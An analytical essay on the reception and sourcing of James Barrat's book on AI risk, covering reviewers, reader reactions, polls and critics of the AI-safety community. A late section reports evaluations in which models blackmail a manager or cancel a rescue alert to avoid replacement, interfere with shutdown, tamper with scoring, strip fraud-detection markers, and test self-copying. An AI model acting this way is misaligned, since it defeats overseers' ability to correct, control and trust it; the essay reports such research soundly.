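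Miller also interviewed Barrat for his podcast, where Barrat said that everyone in the field knew about the risk of runaway AI but nobody spent any time on it. He blamed this on "normalcy bias", the assumption that something terrible won't happen because it hasn't happened yet. Miller jokingly asked whether Barrat was buying his family a desert island. Barrat answered that an alarming number of highly placed people in AI had told him about retreats they could flee to. He gave no names, so nobody could check this, and it is somewhat at odds with his claim that these people gave the danger no thought.

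Ronald Bailey, the science correspondent of the libertarian magazine *Reason*, made the boldest claim about Barrat's sources. He wrote in *Is Skynet Inevitable?* that Barrat had talked to "all the significant American players" in the effort to create self-improving AGI. This claim is narrower than it sounds, because "American" excludes DeepMind in London and Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland, and "self-improving" excludes nearly everyone who was training neural networks.

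Even the narrow claim is doubtful. Itamar Arel, who planned AGI research with Ben Goertzel, worked in Tennessee and does not appear in the book's index. Barrat also believed that Google had a hidden AGI project, and Miller reported that the company "isn't talking". If Barrat was right, he had learned little from the most significant player of all. In his review on Fourmilab, the programmer John Walker pointed out that some of the work was going on in "stealth companies" and secret government programmes, and no reviewer could have known whether Barrat had reached them all. Bailey did not explain how he knew who the players were, and probably got the list from the book.

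The remaining reviewers wrote briefly or came later. Science News summarised Omohundro's argument but attributed it only to "one AI researcher", so its readers could not look him up. Allison Berke, in her essay for the Air Force journal, compared Barrat's book with those by Ray Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom. She thought the authors differed because they were interested in different questions. That explains much of the difference, but she did not consider that they had also listened to different people.

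Kirkus Reviews (2013), a trade magazine for booksellers and librarians, came closest to describing the choice of sources. In a short notice posted a month before publication, its reviewer wrote that enthusiasts dominated the discussion of AI and that Barrat had given a thoughtful account of the worries of an alarmed minority. Readers of Kirkus therefore knew that the book presented a minority view. But no reviewer in this group asked who was missing from the book, and only McCluskey, on his blog, asked why experts disagreed.

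One sign that this mattered is that the reviewers came away with very different ideas of what AI researchers thought.

| Reviewer | Account of opinion in the field |
|---|---|
| Kirkus Reviews | Mostly enthusiastic, with an alarmed minority that may be growing |
| Marcus | Virtually everyone expects machines to overtake people eventually |
| Baum | Most AI researchers dismiss a takeover; AGI researchers are divided |
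| Science News | A growing number of "AI visionaries" have misgivings |
| Miller | Everyone knows about the risk, but nobody spends time on it |
| Bailey | Most leading research organisations are oblivious to the problem |

Some of these accounts are compatible. A researcher could expect machines to overtake people in a century, feel cheerful about it and never think about the danger. But Miller's readers would have believed that the profession privately shared Barrat's fears, while Baum's would have believed that it mostly rejected them. Baum had surveyed AGI researchers himself and Marcus knew the field, whereas Miller relied on what Barrat had told him.

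Macmillan, the publisher, later made the reviews sound more alike than they were. It quotes Marcus's remark that Barrat "lays out a strong case" for being at least a little worried, but omits his objection to the core argument. It quotes in full Bailey's claim about the American players.

### What reviewers thought the danger was

Nearly every reviewer described the same danger, a machine that improves itself until it is far cleverer than people and then destroys them, on purpose or through indifference. Bailey explained it using Skynet, the military computer in the *Terminator* films that becomes self-aware and attacks humanity with nuclear weapons. He wrote that Barrat thought something like Skynet was "practically inevitable". Berke called Barrat's AI "a killing machine" that would either seek global domination or wreck the planet by accident while looking for energy and silicon.

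The film comparison told readers at once what was at stake, but it fit Barrat's argument poorly. Skynet attacks because it sees people as a threat, while Barrat had taken care to explain that a machine could kill everyone without any hostility. Bailey did quote Yudkowsky's line about the atoms people are made of. Walker made a better comparison by asking whether builders consider the wishes of the bacteria in the soil.

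Several reviewers also thought that the danger would begin when machines became self-aware, a reading that Barrat's wording encouraged. According to Science News, Barrat argued that a computer would become self-aware and then lose interest in staying under human control. In January 2014 the blogger at Quicksilber pointed out that nobody knew how to program conscious awareness, and that a machine would seem to need it to plot against humanity, since it would have to know that both it and humans existed. He therefore doubted Barrat's timetable, although Omohundro had never made self-awareness a condition of the danger.

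Marcus and Miller gave more space to other dangers. Marcus mentioned unemployment and telephoned Vaibhav Garg, a computer-risk specialist at Drexel University, who described how companies feed people's data to algorithms without letting them check or correct it. Miller stressed an arms race between the Pentagon and China, and the debate over drones that could kill without a human decision. Berke complained that Barrat and Bostrom used current technology, such as digital assistants, only to show that full AI was coming. She wanted more on what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid a crash, or how Siri should answer a suicidal user. She also noted that Barrat, Bostrom and Kurzweil, the three authors she was reviewing, said little about how people had so far used cooperation and safeguards to avoid the worst outcomes predicted for earlier technologies, such as nuclear weapons.

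Baum complained mainly that Barrat offered few solutions. He counted "only about half a chapter" on what anyone could do, and thought Al Gore's climate film *An Inconvenient Truth* had the same fault. Baum saw two options, designing safe AI and not designing dangerous AI. For the second, he suggested starting with a ban on high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares in fractions of a second.

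According to Bailey's review, Barrat did discuss possible remedies, including keeping the machine in a box, making it friendly, proving each version safe before letting it help build the next, giving it components that expire by default, merging with it, and giving up the research. But Barrat argued against most of these, and Bailey noted that the book ended with no grand proposals for regulating or banning AI, only an invitation to join the conversation. Reviewers who wanted action had to propose it themselves, as Miller did when he asked President Obama to set up a commission.

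### What readers wrote

Reader reviews are weak evidence about what the public learned. Reviewers chose to read the book and then to write about it, and nobody knows how many people read it and wrote nothing. Goodreads, a website where members rate books, lists about 3,900 ratings of *Our Final Invention*, 61% of them four or five stars. It also has 479 written reviews of the book and shows thirty of them first. These thirty are not a random sample, and at least two of the reviewers received free advance copies. Another had come to the subject through Yudkowsky and other MIRI researchers, and wrote that he was "already firmly in agreement" when he opened the book.

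Seventeen of the thirty reviews date from 2013 to 2016. Fourteen of these describe the danger as a machine smarter than people that threatens humanity or escapes its control. Five mention military research, and five mention cyberattacks or damage to power grids and financial markets. Barrat covers these attacks and damage in a later chapter, which one reviewer found the most interesting in the book. Only one review mentions machines taking over people's work, and it does so in passing. One lists the mass collection of personal data. None mentions algorithms that discriminate, or a government using an obedient AI against its own citizens.

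Some readers accepted Barrat's forecast without sharing his alarm. One wrote that if humanity's destiny was to become extinct at the hands of something far smarter, "so be it". Another could imagine worse futures than one in which people created a higher intelligence and faded away. Barrat spent most of the book arguing that such machines were coming and would be dangerous, and he seems to have assumed that readers would think human extinction was bad.

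Other readers made similar complaints to Baum's. One, who had an advance copy, found every proposed remedy "presented as doomed to fail anyway". She did not know what to do with the information because she was not going to give up her smartphone. Another finished the book "not entirely sure what to do" because she was not centrally involved, and hoped that the people who were would have to read it.

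A few readers were suspicious of how Barrat used his sources. A reviewer in 2015 was annoyed that he would present a scientist's theory and immediately say the scientist was wrong. Another, in early 2016, admired the book but thought Barrat had found what he was looking for, just as optimistic AI researchers did. In 2018 a reader objected to second-hand accounts of people changing their minds shortly before they died, probably meaning I. J. Good. Barrat's evidence about Good was much better than she remembered, since he had a note that Good himself had written eleven years before his death. None of the thirty asked why the people building the most successful AI systems were missing.

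Goodreads members also save passages they like, which give a different view of what stayed with them. On the site's page of quotations from the book, six of the first thirty passages are Omohundro's words or Barrat's explanations of his argument, and three more are Yudkowsky's. The top passage describes well-meant instructions going wrong: an AI asked for safety locks the person up at home, and one asked for happiness stimulates the brain's pleasure centres without end. The opening chapter has no such example, so at least some readers got the idea from elsewhere in the book.

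It is often impossible to tell what readers learned from Barrat and what they learned from others. A reviewer in 2017 credited him with a story about a machine that practises handwriting for business letters until it wipes out humanity, but the story appears to come from Tim Urban's Wait But Why article, which had led the reviewer to the book. The same reviewer raised a good objection to the line about atoms. All living things together hold perhaps 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, while the Earth's crust holds tens of thousands of times as much, so an AI that needed carbon would be unlikely to start with people. The objection is right about carbon, but a machine that covered the planet with factories would still take people's farmland, even if it had no use for their bodies.

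### Musk's recommendation

Barrat's book got its most famous recommendation from Elon Musk. In August 2014, the Christian Science Monitor article *Elon Musk* reported his tweet recommending Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which users shared or favourited thousands of times. Musk then added that Barrat's book was "also worth reading", as quoted by the book-summary service Shortform. The Monitor article also said that Musk was investing in Vicarious, one of the seven organisations Barrat had listed as trying to build human-level intelligence.

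Later accounts exaggerated Musk's recommendation. Some years afterward, Money's *5 books about the future that tech billionaire Elon Musk swears by* collected titles that Musk had praised on different occasions, including a guide to structural engineering and Barrat's *Our Final Invention*. Open Road Media, which promotes e-books, now advertises Barrat's book as one of Musk's five essential books about the future. This claim probably comes from Money's list. If so, a journalist chose the five, and Musk had said only that Barrat's book was also worth reading.

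Two of the thirty Goodreads reviewers of Barrat's book, both writing in 2018, mentioned Musk's recommendation, which could evidently attract readers without making them agree with Barrat. One liked the survey of the field but thought the second half felt like "fear mongering", and the other called the book a scare story and not particularly interesting.

Bostrom's bestseller reached a far larger audience than Barrat's book, and so did the warnings of Stephen Hawking and Musk, which newspapers around the world reported. Marcus returned to the subject in December 2014 with *Artificial Intelligence Isn't a Threat–Yet*, which the *Wall Street Journal* presented as a response to Hawking and Musk. Hawking had recently suggested that AI could threaten the species, and Musk had told an audience at MIT that developing it was like "summoning the demon". Marcus (2014) thought they had a point but believed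 the existential threat was many decades off. He was more concerned that people were already handing a great deal of control to automated systems.

### Newspapers and polls

The best evidence on the wider public debate is *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016), a study of more than 8,000 *New York Times* paragraphs, published between 1986 and 2016, that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid online workers rated how optimistic each paragraph was about AI and marked which items on a list of hopes and fears it expressed. Eric Horvitz had convened the 2009 Asilomar meeting.

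Coverage of AI rose steeply from late 2009, four years before Barrat's book came out. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout, but the share of AI articles expressing a fear of losing control more than tripled compared with the 1980s. Worry about jobs also increased sharply in the last few years. Between 2010 and 2015, the keywords most closely linked to AI included "doomsday", "driverless vehicles" and "start-ups".

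Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of losing control of AI in thirty years, and they counted a paragraph if just one of its three readers saw that fear in it. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about one label in five was wrong. To see whether the trend held outside one newspaper, they trained a program on the labelled paragraphs and ran it on five years of Reddit posts, where the fear of losing control followed a similar path. Their list of fears included loss of control, unemployment and weapons, but not privacy or discrimination, so the study cannot show whether those worries were also growing.

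Polls suggest that ordinary people worried more about work than Barrat's readers did. In a 2015 survey by the Monmouth University Polling Institute, majorities of Americans expected intelligent machines to harm jobs and to do little for their quality of life. Business Insider's *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity* (2016) reported a YouGov survey for the British Science Association in which 36% called AI a threat to humanity's long-term survival.

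That figure depends heavily on the question. Also in 2016, YouGov asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reports that only 5% picked robots or AI. Many people would agree that AI was a threat if an interviewer suggested it, but few chose it ahead of nuclear war or climate change. YouGov repeated the question for years and found a sudden ten-point rise only in 2023, when millions of people had used ChatGPT and prominent AI scientists were themselves warning of extinction.

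## Did the narrow choice of sources mislead readers?

When worry about AI jumped in 2023, researchers were already studying how the idea of an AI catastrophe had spread. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024) calls the people behind the idea an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Some critics go further and argue that this group determined how the public sees AI's dangers and drew attention away from other harms. If they are right, Barrat helped, because his was the first book by a journalist to present the group's view to general readers.

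### The case against the circle

Ahmed and colleagues open their paper with an imaginary computer science student who wants to do good. The student joins a campus club that reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows forums about the future of AI, and takes a job building large language models, the programs behind chatbots. The student then notices that the same community is shaping what companies, universities, journalists and politicians think about AI. The researchers found that the community sustains itself through forums, career advice, forecasting, technical research and prize competitions.

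This is source dependence on a much larger scale than Barrat's. A reporter in 2023 could have interviewed a professor, an engineer and a congressional aide who had all learned the argument on the same forums, and counted them as three independent sources.

Money helped the community grow. In Hendrix's 2024 interview *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed described computer scientists who took grants from a fund set up by Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur later convicted of fraud, without looking into the ideas behind the money. Jacob Metcalf, another guest, said that nonprofits with similar views spent $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress, and asked how much room that left for other views. Ahmed later told UCLA DataX, in *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, that philanthropists also paid to place journalists in major newsrooms. She estimated that about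 a fifth of the people on *Time* magazine's recent lists of the 100 most influential people in AI came from AI safety. A reader who didn't know the field might well take their views for the field's consensus.

The science journalist Adam Becker makes the political case in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He told Hendrix (2025), in *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, that technology billionaires had found a philosophy in which their own interests coincide with humanity's. His book holds that whoever sets the terms of conversations about the future has power in the present. Karpf, in *Book Review*, praised him for documenting how the billionaires and writers such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom support each other. According to Science News' *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous*, Becker argues that visions of superintelligence divert attention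 from global warming, inequality and nuclear war, which are political problems that no machine will solve.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue*, make a similar complaint about regulation. They think speculation about the worst possible outcome makes it harder to regulate present harms, and they want regulators to look at how people and institutions already use AI.

Much of this fits Barrat's book. Wealthy technologists funded MIRI and praised the book, and few of the book's early online reviewers mentioned any harm other than a machine escaping or attacking.

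But it's hard to show that one worry pushed out another. We know from the reviews what Barrat wrote about, but his readers might not have worried any more about discrimination without his book. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately studied one community in depth and left its rivals for others to study, so their paper can't show what the rivals lost.

In experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested how headlines about AI affected the worries of 10,800 people. The headlines were about AI catastrophe, AI's immediate harms or its benefits. People who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or jobs. In every group, people worried more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

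The critics have a stronger case about money and legislators' time, because both are limited. But most of their evidence comes from after 2020, and it's hard to see what MIRI could have crowded out in 2012, when it was so small.

### Replies to Becker

David Wood, a British futurist who had written about superintelligence for years, was furious about Becker's book. In *The most dangerous book about AI ever written*, Wood (2025) agreed with much of what Becker wrote about the billionaires but accused him of attacking strawmen. According to Wood, Becker supposes that engineers would have to understand the human brain and copy it in detail before they could build a superintelligence. Deep learning removed that requirement, because engineers train systems and find out afterwards what they can do.

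Becker also doubts that general intelligence is a single quantity. Wood imagines chimpanzees reassuring one another that no single measure captures all the ways humans outdo them.

Wood's first criticism could apply to Barrat too. To explain neural networks, Barrat turned to people who were modelling the brain. So both a book warning about superintelligence and a book ridiculing the idea gave too much weight to copying the brain and too little to training.

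Becker told Hendrix flatly that AGI was not coming in the way its promoters think. That was a bold claim in 2025, and it already looks worse now that AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Others still hold a version of his view. Newport, for example, argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create a superintelligence. But Becker's argument doesn't depend on the prediction. If a few companies can build very powerful machines, his question about who gets to decide their future matters even more.

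Becker's own sourcing is also a problem. *More Everything Forever*, a forum post named after his book (Del Río Rodríguez, 2025), summarises a chapter in which he accuses the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill of being out of step with scientific opinion on extreme climate change. Someone in the comments followed Becker's notes to a philosopher's review of MacAskill's book and an article by Émile Torres, a former member of the movement and now one of its harshest critics, who had contacted "a number of leading researchers". Becker may be right about the climate, but he relied partly on a critic he already agreed with to establish what climate scientists think, much as Barrat had done with AI researchers.

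### The case for Barrat's sources

Barrat's defenders can argue that he had few specialists to consult. In 2012 about half a dozen people in the world were paid mainly to study the risk from superintelligence, and he talked to or read most of the important ones. His defenders can also argue that he didn't need to give equal time to people who hadn't studied the risk, just as a reporter writing about a rare disease doesn't need to give equal time to doctors who have never seen a case.

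Interviewing more people would mostly have added dismissals from researchers like those at Asilomar in 2009. Many of them had good reasons to think AGI was far away, but far fewer had worked through what such a machine would do if it arrived. Readers would therefore have learned little about its behavior from their opinions.

Geoffrey Hinton, the world's leading expert on deep learning, is the best example. In 2015 he told Bostrom that he did not expect AI before 2070. Eight years later he resigned from Google to warn about the risks. *The human era is ending* (Gray, 2023) reported that he now thought it "quite conceivable" that humanity was only a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence. If Barrat had reached him in 2012, Hinton would probably have reassured Barrat's readers about the timing, and by his own later account he would have been wrong.

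People outside the circle had also voiced the worry. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* notes that Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that the "dominance of the machine" was coming nearer as machines became more capable. Barrat could have found this eminent, independent source in any university library.

A criticism by Torres also helps defend the narrow choice of sources. Torres told Hendrix that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew out of the movement that produced these ideas, and that without it people would almost certainly not be talking about AGI now. If that is even partly true, a reporter who spent 2011 with the AI-risk circle had found the people whose ideas would lead to the most important companies in AI. Barrat's mistake was to miss DeepMind, which was already part of that world.

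The defence applies less well to the people he left out. Shane Legg and Jürgen Schmidhuber, for instance, did not dismiss the danger. Even a dismissal is useful if it comes with a reason, because readers can then judge the reason.

A small group also tends to leave parts of its argument unwritten, since everyone in it already knows them. Goertzel complained about this in 2010. Fifteen years later, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, still complained that there was "no standard argument to respond to" and no single text that united the AI safety community. They run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate human work, so they have a stake in the answer. But Kraus (2025), who has no such stake, also found important steps unsettled in the book that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares had just published, as he explained in *The Case for AI Doom Rests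 on Three Unsettled Questions*. If a reporter had put outsiders' objections to the group's members in 2012, they might have written more of the argument down.

### The book's claims and AI in 2026

Barrat took from Omohundro the claim that a capable machine would resist anyone trying to switch it off or change its goal. Laboratories can now test this claim. In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported an experiment on sixteen leading models from several developers. Each model worked in a fictional company and read e-mails showing that a manager meant to replace it. Many threatened the manager at least some of the time to prevent this.

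In another version of the test, the manager was trapped in a room without enough oxygen, and a model could cancel the alert that would bring help. Most of the models did so in at least some runs, which is disturbing. Barrat appears to have been describing this experiment when he told WXXI that the AI "arranged" for its maker to be gassed, but that is an exaggeration. The experimenters had invented the emergency, and Anthropic described the scenario as extremely contrived.

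Palisade Research, an independent group, ran a simpler test the same year. It told OpenAI's o3 model to work through arithmetic problems and to allow a shutdown if one came. In 7 runs out of 100, o3 interfered with the shutdown anyway. Two researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. In their version of the test, the interference stopped once they said clearly that the shutdown did. Palisade later found other models that kept interfering despite explicit instructions.

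These results partly support Barrat's claim. The models behaved as Omohundro's argument predicts, but possibly because they were imitating the human writing they learned from, which included decades of stories about computers that refuse to be unplugged. If so, better training might remove the behavior. But if the models are reasoning like Omohundro's chess robot, the behavior should get stronger as they get better at planning.

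The related claim that machines would pursue their goals by means their makers didn't intend has held up better. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that o3 had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks, usually by tampering with the scoring instead of doing the work. It cheated even though it could identify what people meant. When METR asked o3 whether the cheating was what the user had wanted, it answered no all ten times.

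Barrat was right that people would build powerful systems they could not explain. In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers published a method for tracing some of the steps one of their models takes to reach an answer. It gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In one case, the model added 36 and 59 by estimating the size of the answer and, in parallel, working out its last digit. When the model was asked how it had done the sum, its answer described the school method of carrying the one.

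This progress counts against Barrat's stronger claim that nobody could ever understand what goes on inside such a system. But the model's own explanation was wrong, and a method that works a quarter of the time isn't enough to certify that a system is safe.

**AI doing AI research.** Good's idea depends on machines helping to design machines, and they now do. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and test programs, had made one of the calculations used in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, cutting Gemini's training time by 1%. Evan Dawson, who interviewed Barrat for WXXI in May 2026, recalled Jack Clark of Anthropic forecasting that AI would write 99% of the company's code by the end of the year.

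The companies take the possible consequences seriously. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, Anthropic responded in June 2026 to the danger of AI that edits its own code beyond human oversight by proposing a way to monitor and enforce an optional pause in development. Barrat was right that AI would help with AI research. Nobody yet knows whether that help will compound fast enough to cause an intelligence explosion, since a 1% saving may or may not lead to further savings.

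The Busy Child improves by rewriting its own source code, and this is the part of the book that has aged worst. A language model's source code is fairly short. Nearly everything the model can do depends on billions of weights, which it acquires in training, and neither people nor models can usefully edit those by hand. Companies make better models by training new ones with more computing power, better data and better methods.

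Something like the Busy Child does exist on a small scale. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI and researchers at the University of British Columbia built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding assistant that rewrites the program around its language model but leaves the model itself unchanged. Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, its score on a standard test of fixing software rose from 20% to 50%. The system also cheated at times, for example by removing the markers that its makers used to detect false reports. Barrat was wrong, however, about where most of the improvement would come from.

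**A jump to superintelligence in days.** Strictly speaking, this is untested, because Barrat's two days start from human-level AI, and people still disagree about whether any system has reached it. Progress toward that level has been gradual, though. METR compared models by the length of the tasks they had an even chance of completing, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. In March 2025 it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months for six years, and faster toward the end. That is extremely fast by the standards of most industries, but it gave people years of warning to argue about what to do.

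Readers of the opening chapter would instead have expected a machine that nobody outside one laboratory had heard of. Even among people who worry about AI, that view has become less common. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes most AI safety researchers as disagreeing with MIRI about whether a single AI will suddenly take off.

**Isolated machines.** The Busy Child has to escape from a computer with no internet connection. In practice, hardly anyone tried to isolate AI. OpenAI put ChatGPT online in November 2022, and by 2025 companies were selling agents, programs that browse the web and act for their users. In Next Big Idea Club's *The Intelligence Explosion*, Barrat quotes Stuart Russell's complaint that companies were releasing systems they did not understand to hundreds of millions of people and giving those systems credit cards and bank accounts.

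The closest developers have come to keeping a model in a box is limiting who can use it. Dispatches reports that in April 2026 Anthropic was so worried about the hacking skills of its Mythos model that it delayed the general release and gave the model first to selected corporations, so that they could prepare their defences. The British government's AI Security Institute has been testing whether models could copy themselves to other computers without help. In simplified tests of the skills involved, the best models' success rate rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. So Barrat was wrong about the precautions, and if anything too generous to the people who would build these systems, but he was right to ask what would happen if the precautions failed.

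### What Barrat changed

Barrat wrote a new preface for the 2023 British edition. Gray quotes a passage in which Barrat points out that many abilities of OpenAI's language models GPT-3 and GPT-4 were "unplanned", including writing programs and poetry. He also mentions unexpected bad behaviour, such as lying to get past a test meant to keep machines out and professing love to a user.

In the preface, Barrat corrects the first edition's biggest gap without quite admitting to it. He now traces the danger to training, which gives a system abilities its makers didn't choose, and no longer mainly to a program that edits itself. However, he also wrote that the models translated languages "they were not trained on". In fact, about 7% of the words in GPT-3's training text were in languages other than English. The surprise was that nobody had set out to teach it to translate. Barrat later got this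 right in his 2025 summary for Next Big Idea Club, where he wrote only that nobody had programmed the models to do it.

Gray, a philosopher, called Barrat "rigorously empirical" and thought the book prescient. He also quoted Good's sentence about the last invention but left out its condition that the machine be docile, the same omission Barrat complains about in the book.

The publishers claimed more for the new edition. Jonathan Ball, which sells it in South Africa, told buyers that the book had predicted much of the "intelligence explosion" now ripping through our culture. No intelligence explosion in Good's sense had happened, though there had been a boom in products that people had trained and released.

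In *The intelligence explosion*, published twelve years after his first book, Barrat (2025) gives the current technology far more room. The chapters "unreliable, unpredictable, and illegal" and "Generative AI on trial" come before three chapters on the explosion itself. Publishers Weekly's *The Intelligence Explosion* mentions propaganda and bias alongside human extinction. In his summary of the book, Barrat also mentions deepfakes, invented academic references, mass surveillance in western China and the military use of AI in Gaza. He now includes the danger of a government using obedient machines against people, which he had passed over quickly in 2013.

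Barrat's sources have also changed. He told WXXI that he had spoken with Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Demis Hassabis and Russell. The first three had little or no place in his first book. He didn't say when he spoke to them or which of the conversations he used in the new book. Blinkist's commercial summary of *The Intelligence Explosion* also lists the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell among its experts. Mitchell is a well-known sceptic about predictions of superintelligence, and Becker also relies on her to criticise surveys about AI risk.

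Barrat's new book, *The Intelligence Explosion*, still draws on the old circle of sources. It again includes Good, Clarke and Bostrom's paperclip machine. Its Goodreads page carries praise from Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, who had been writing about how to confine a dangerous AI since before the first book came out. The Blinkist summary also lists him among Barrat's experts, so, as with Vassar in 2013, someone praising the book also seems to be in it.

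When Dawson asked him in 2026 how the first book had held up, Barrat named one thing he "got really wrong". He had expected a government body such as the National Security Agency to reach AGI before any private company, because he thought it had a secret budget of $50 billion. That was roughly the combined budget of all American intelligence agencies in 2013, and the NSA's share was under $11 billion. His first chapter was closer to the truth than he remembered, since six of the seven organisations it listed as working toward human-level AI were companies.

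He concluded, "So I think I got it mostly right." He did not name deep learning, the source code or the box as things he had missed.

Barrat's view of how quickly machine intelligence will grow has changed a little. He told WXXI that once a machine is as clever as we are, its intelligence will double regularly, within days or perhaps months, until it is a million times greater than ours. The Busy Child had stopped at a thousand times. He still thinks nanotechnology could wipe us out, but his main example is now an attack on the electricity grid, after which people would starve for lack of refrigeration. A listener asked why a machine that fears being turned off would cut the power. Barrat answered that it could black out one region while running in another, or find its own supply of energy, though he couldn't say what that would be.

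When asked what he would do if he were king, he said he would unplug AI. Failing that, he wanted it kept off the internet and away from children and sensitive infrastructure, and he wanted an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 2013 he had imagined engineers disconnecting the internet cable before the trouble started, and he was now asking engineers to do the same.

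### What a deep learning researcher could have told him

Some of the book's mistakes would have been easy to fix in 2012. Any researcher who trained neural networks could have told Barrat that a network stores what it has learned in its weights and improves with more data and computing power. That would have made him doubt that a self-editing program was the obvious route to superintelligence. It might also have led him to a more realistic example of a dangerous AI, since METR's results on cheating are much closer to Itamar Arel's worry about reward-driven machines than to the Busy Child.

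An engineer at Google could also have corrected Barrat's idea of a powerful AI as something isolated, like a virus in a sealed laboratory, if Barrat had just asked what happened to a network once it did well. Companies were putting learning systems that worked straight into products, because that was how the systems made money. In 2012 Google was already using deep networks to recognise speech on Android phones.

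He would have needed a different source to question the two-day timeline. Most deep learning researchers had never studied how fast a self-improving machine might advance, so they would have been guessing. Robin Hanson had, but he was part of the AI-risk circle himself. The mistake came from listening to only one side of that circle, so interviews outside it might not have helped.

Nobody could have told Barrat which company would lead in 2026, since OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet exist. Nobody could have told him that predicting text would lead to general abilities either, but a visitor to Hinton's laboratory in Toronto could have seen an early version of the idea. In 2011 Ilya Sutskever, James Martens and Hinton trained a network for five days on eight graphics cards to guess the next character in a passage of writing. When they gave it the words "The meaning of life is", it continued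 with "the tradition of the ancient human reproduction" and then became less coherent.
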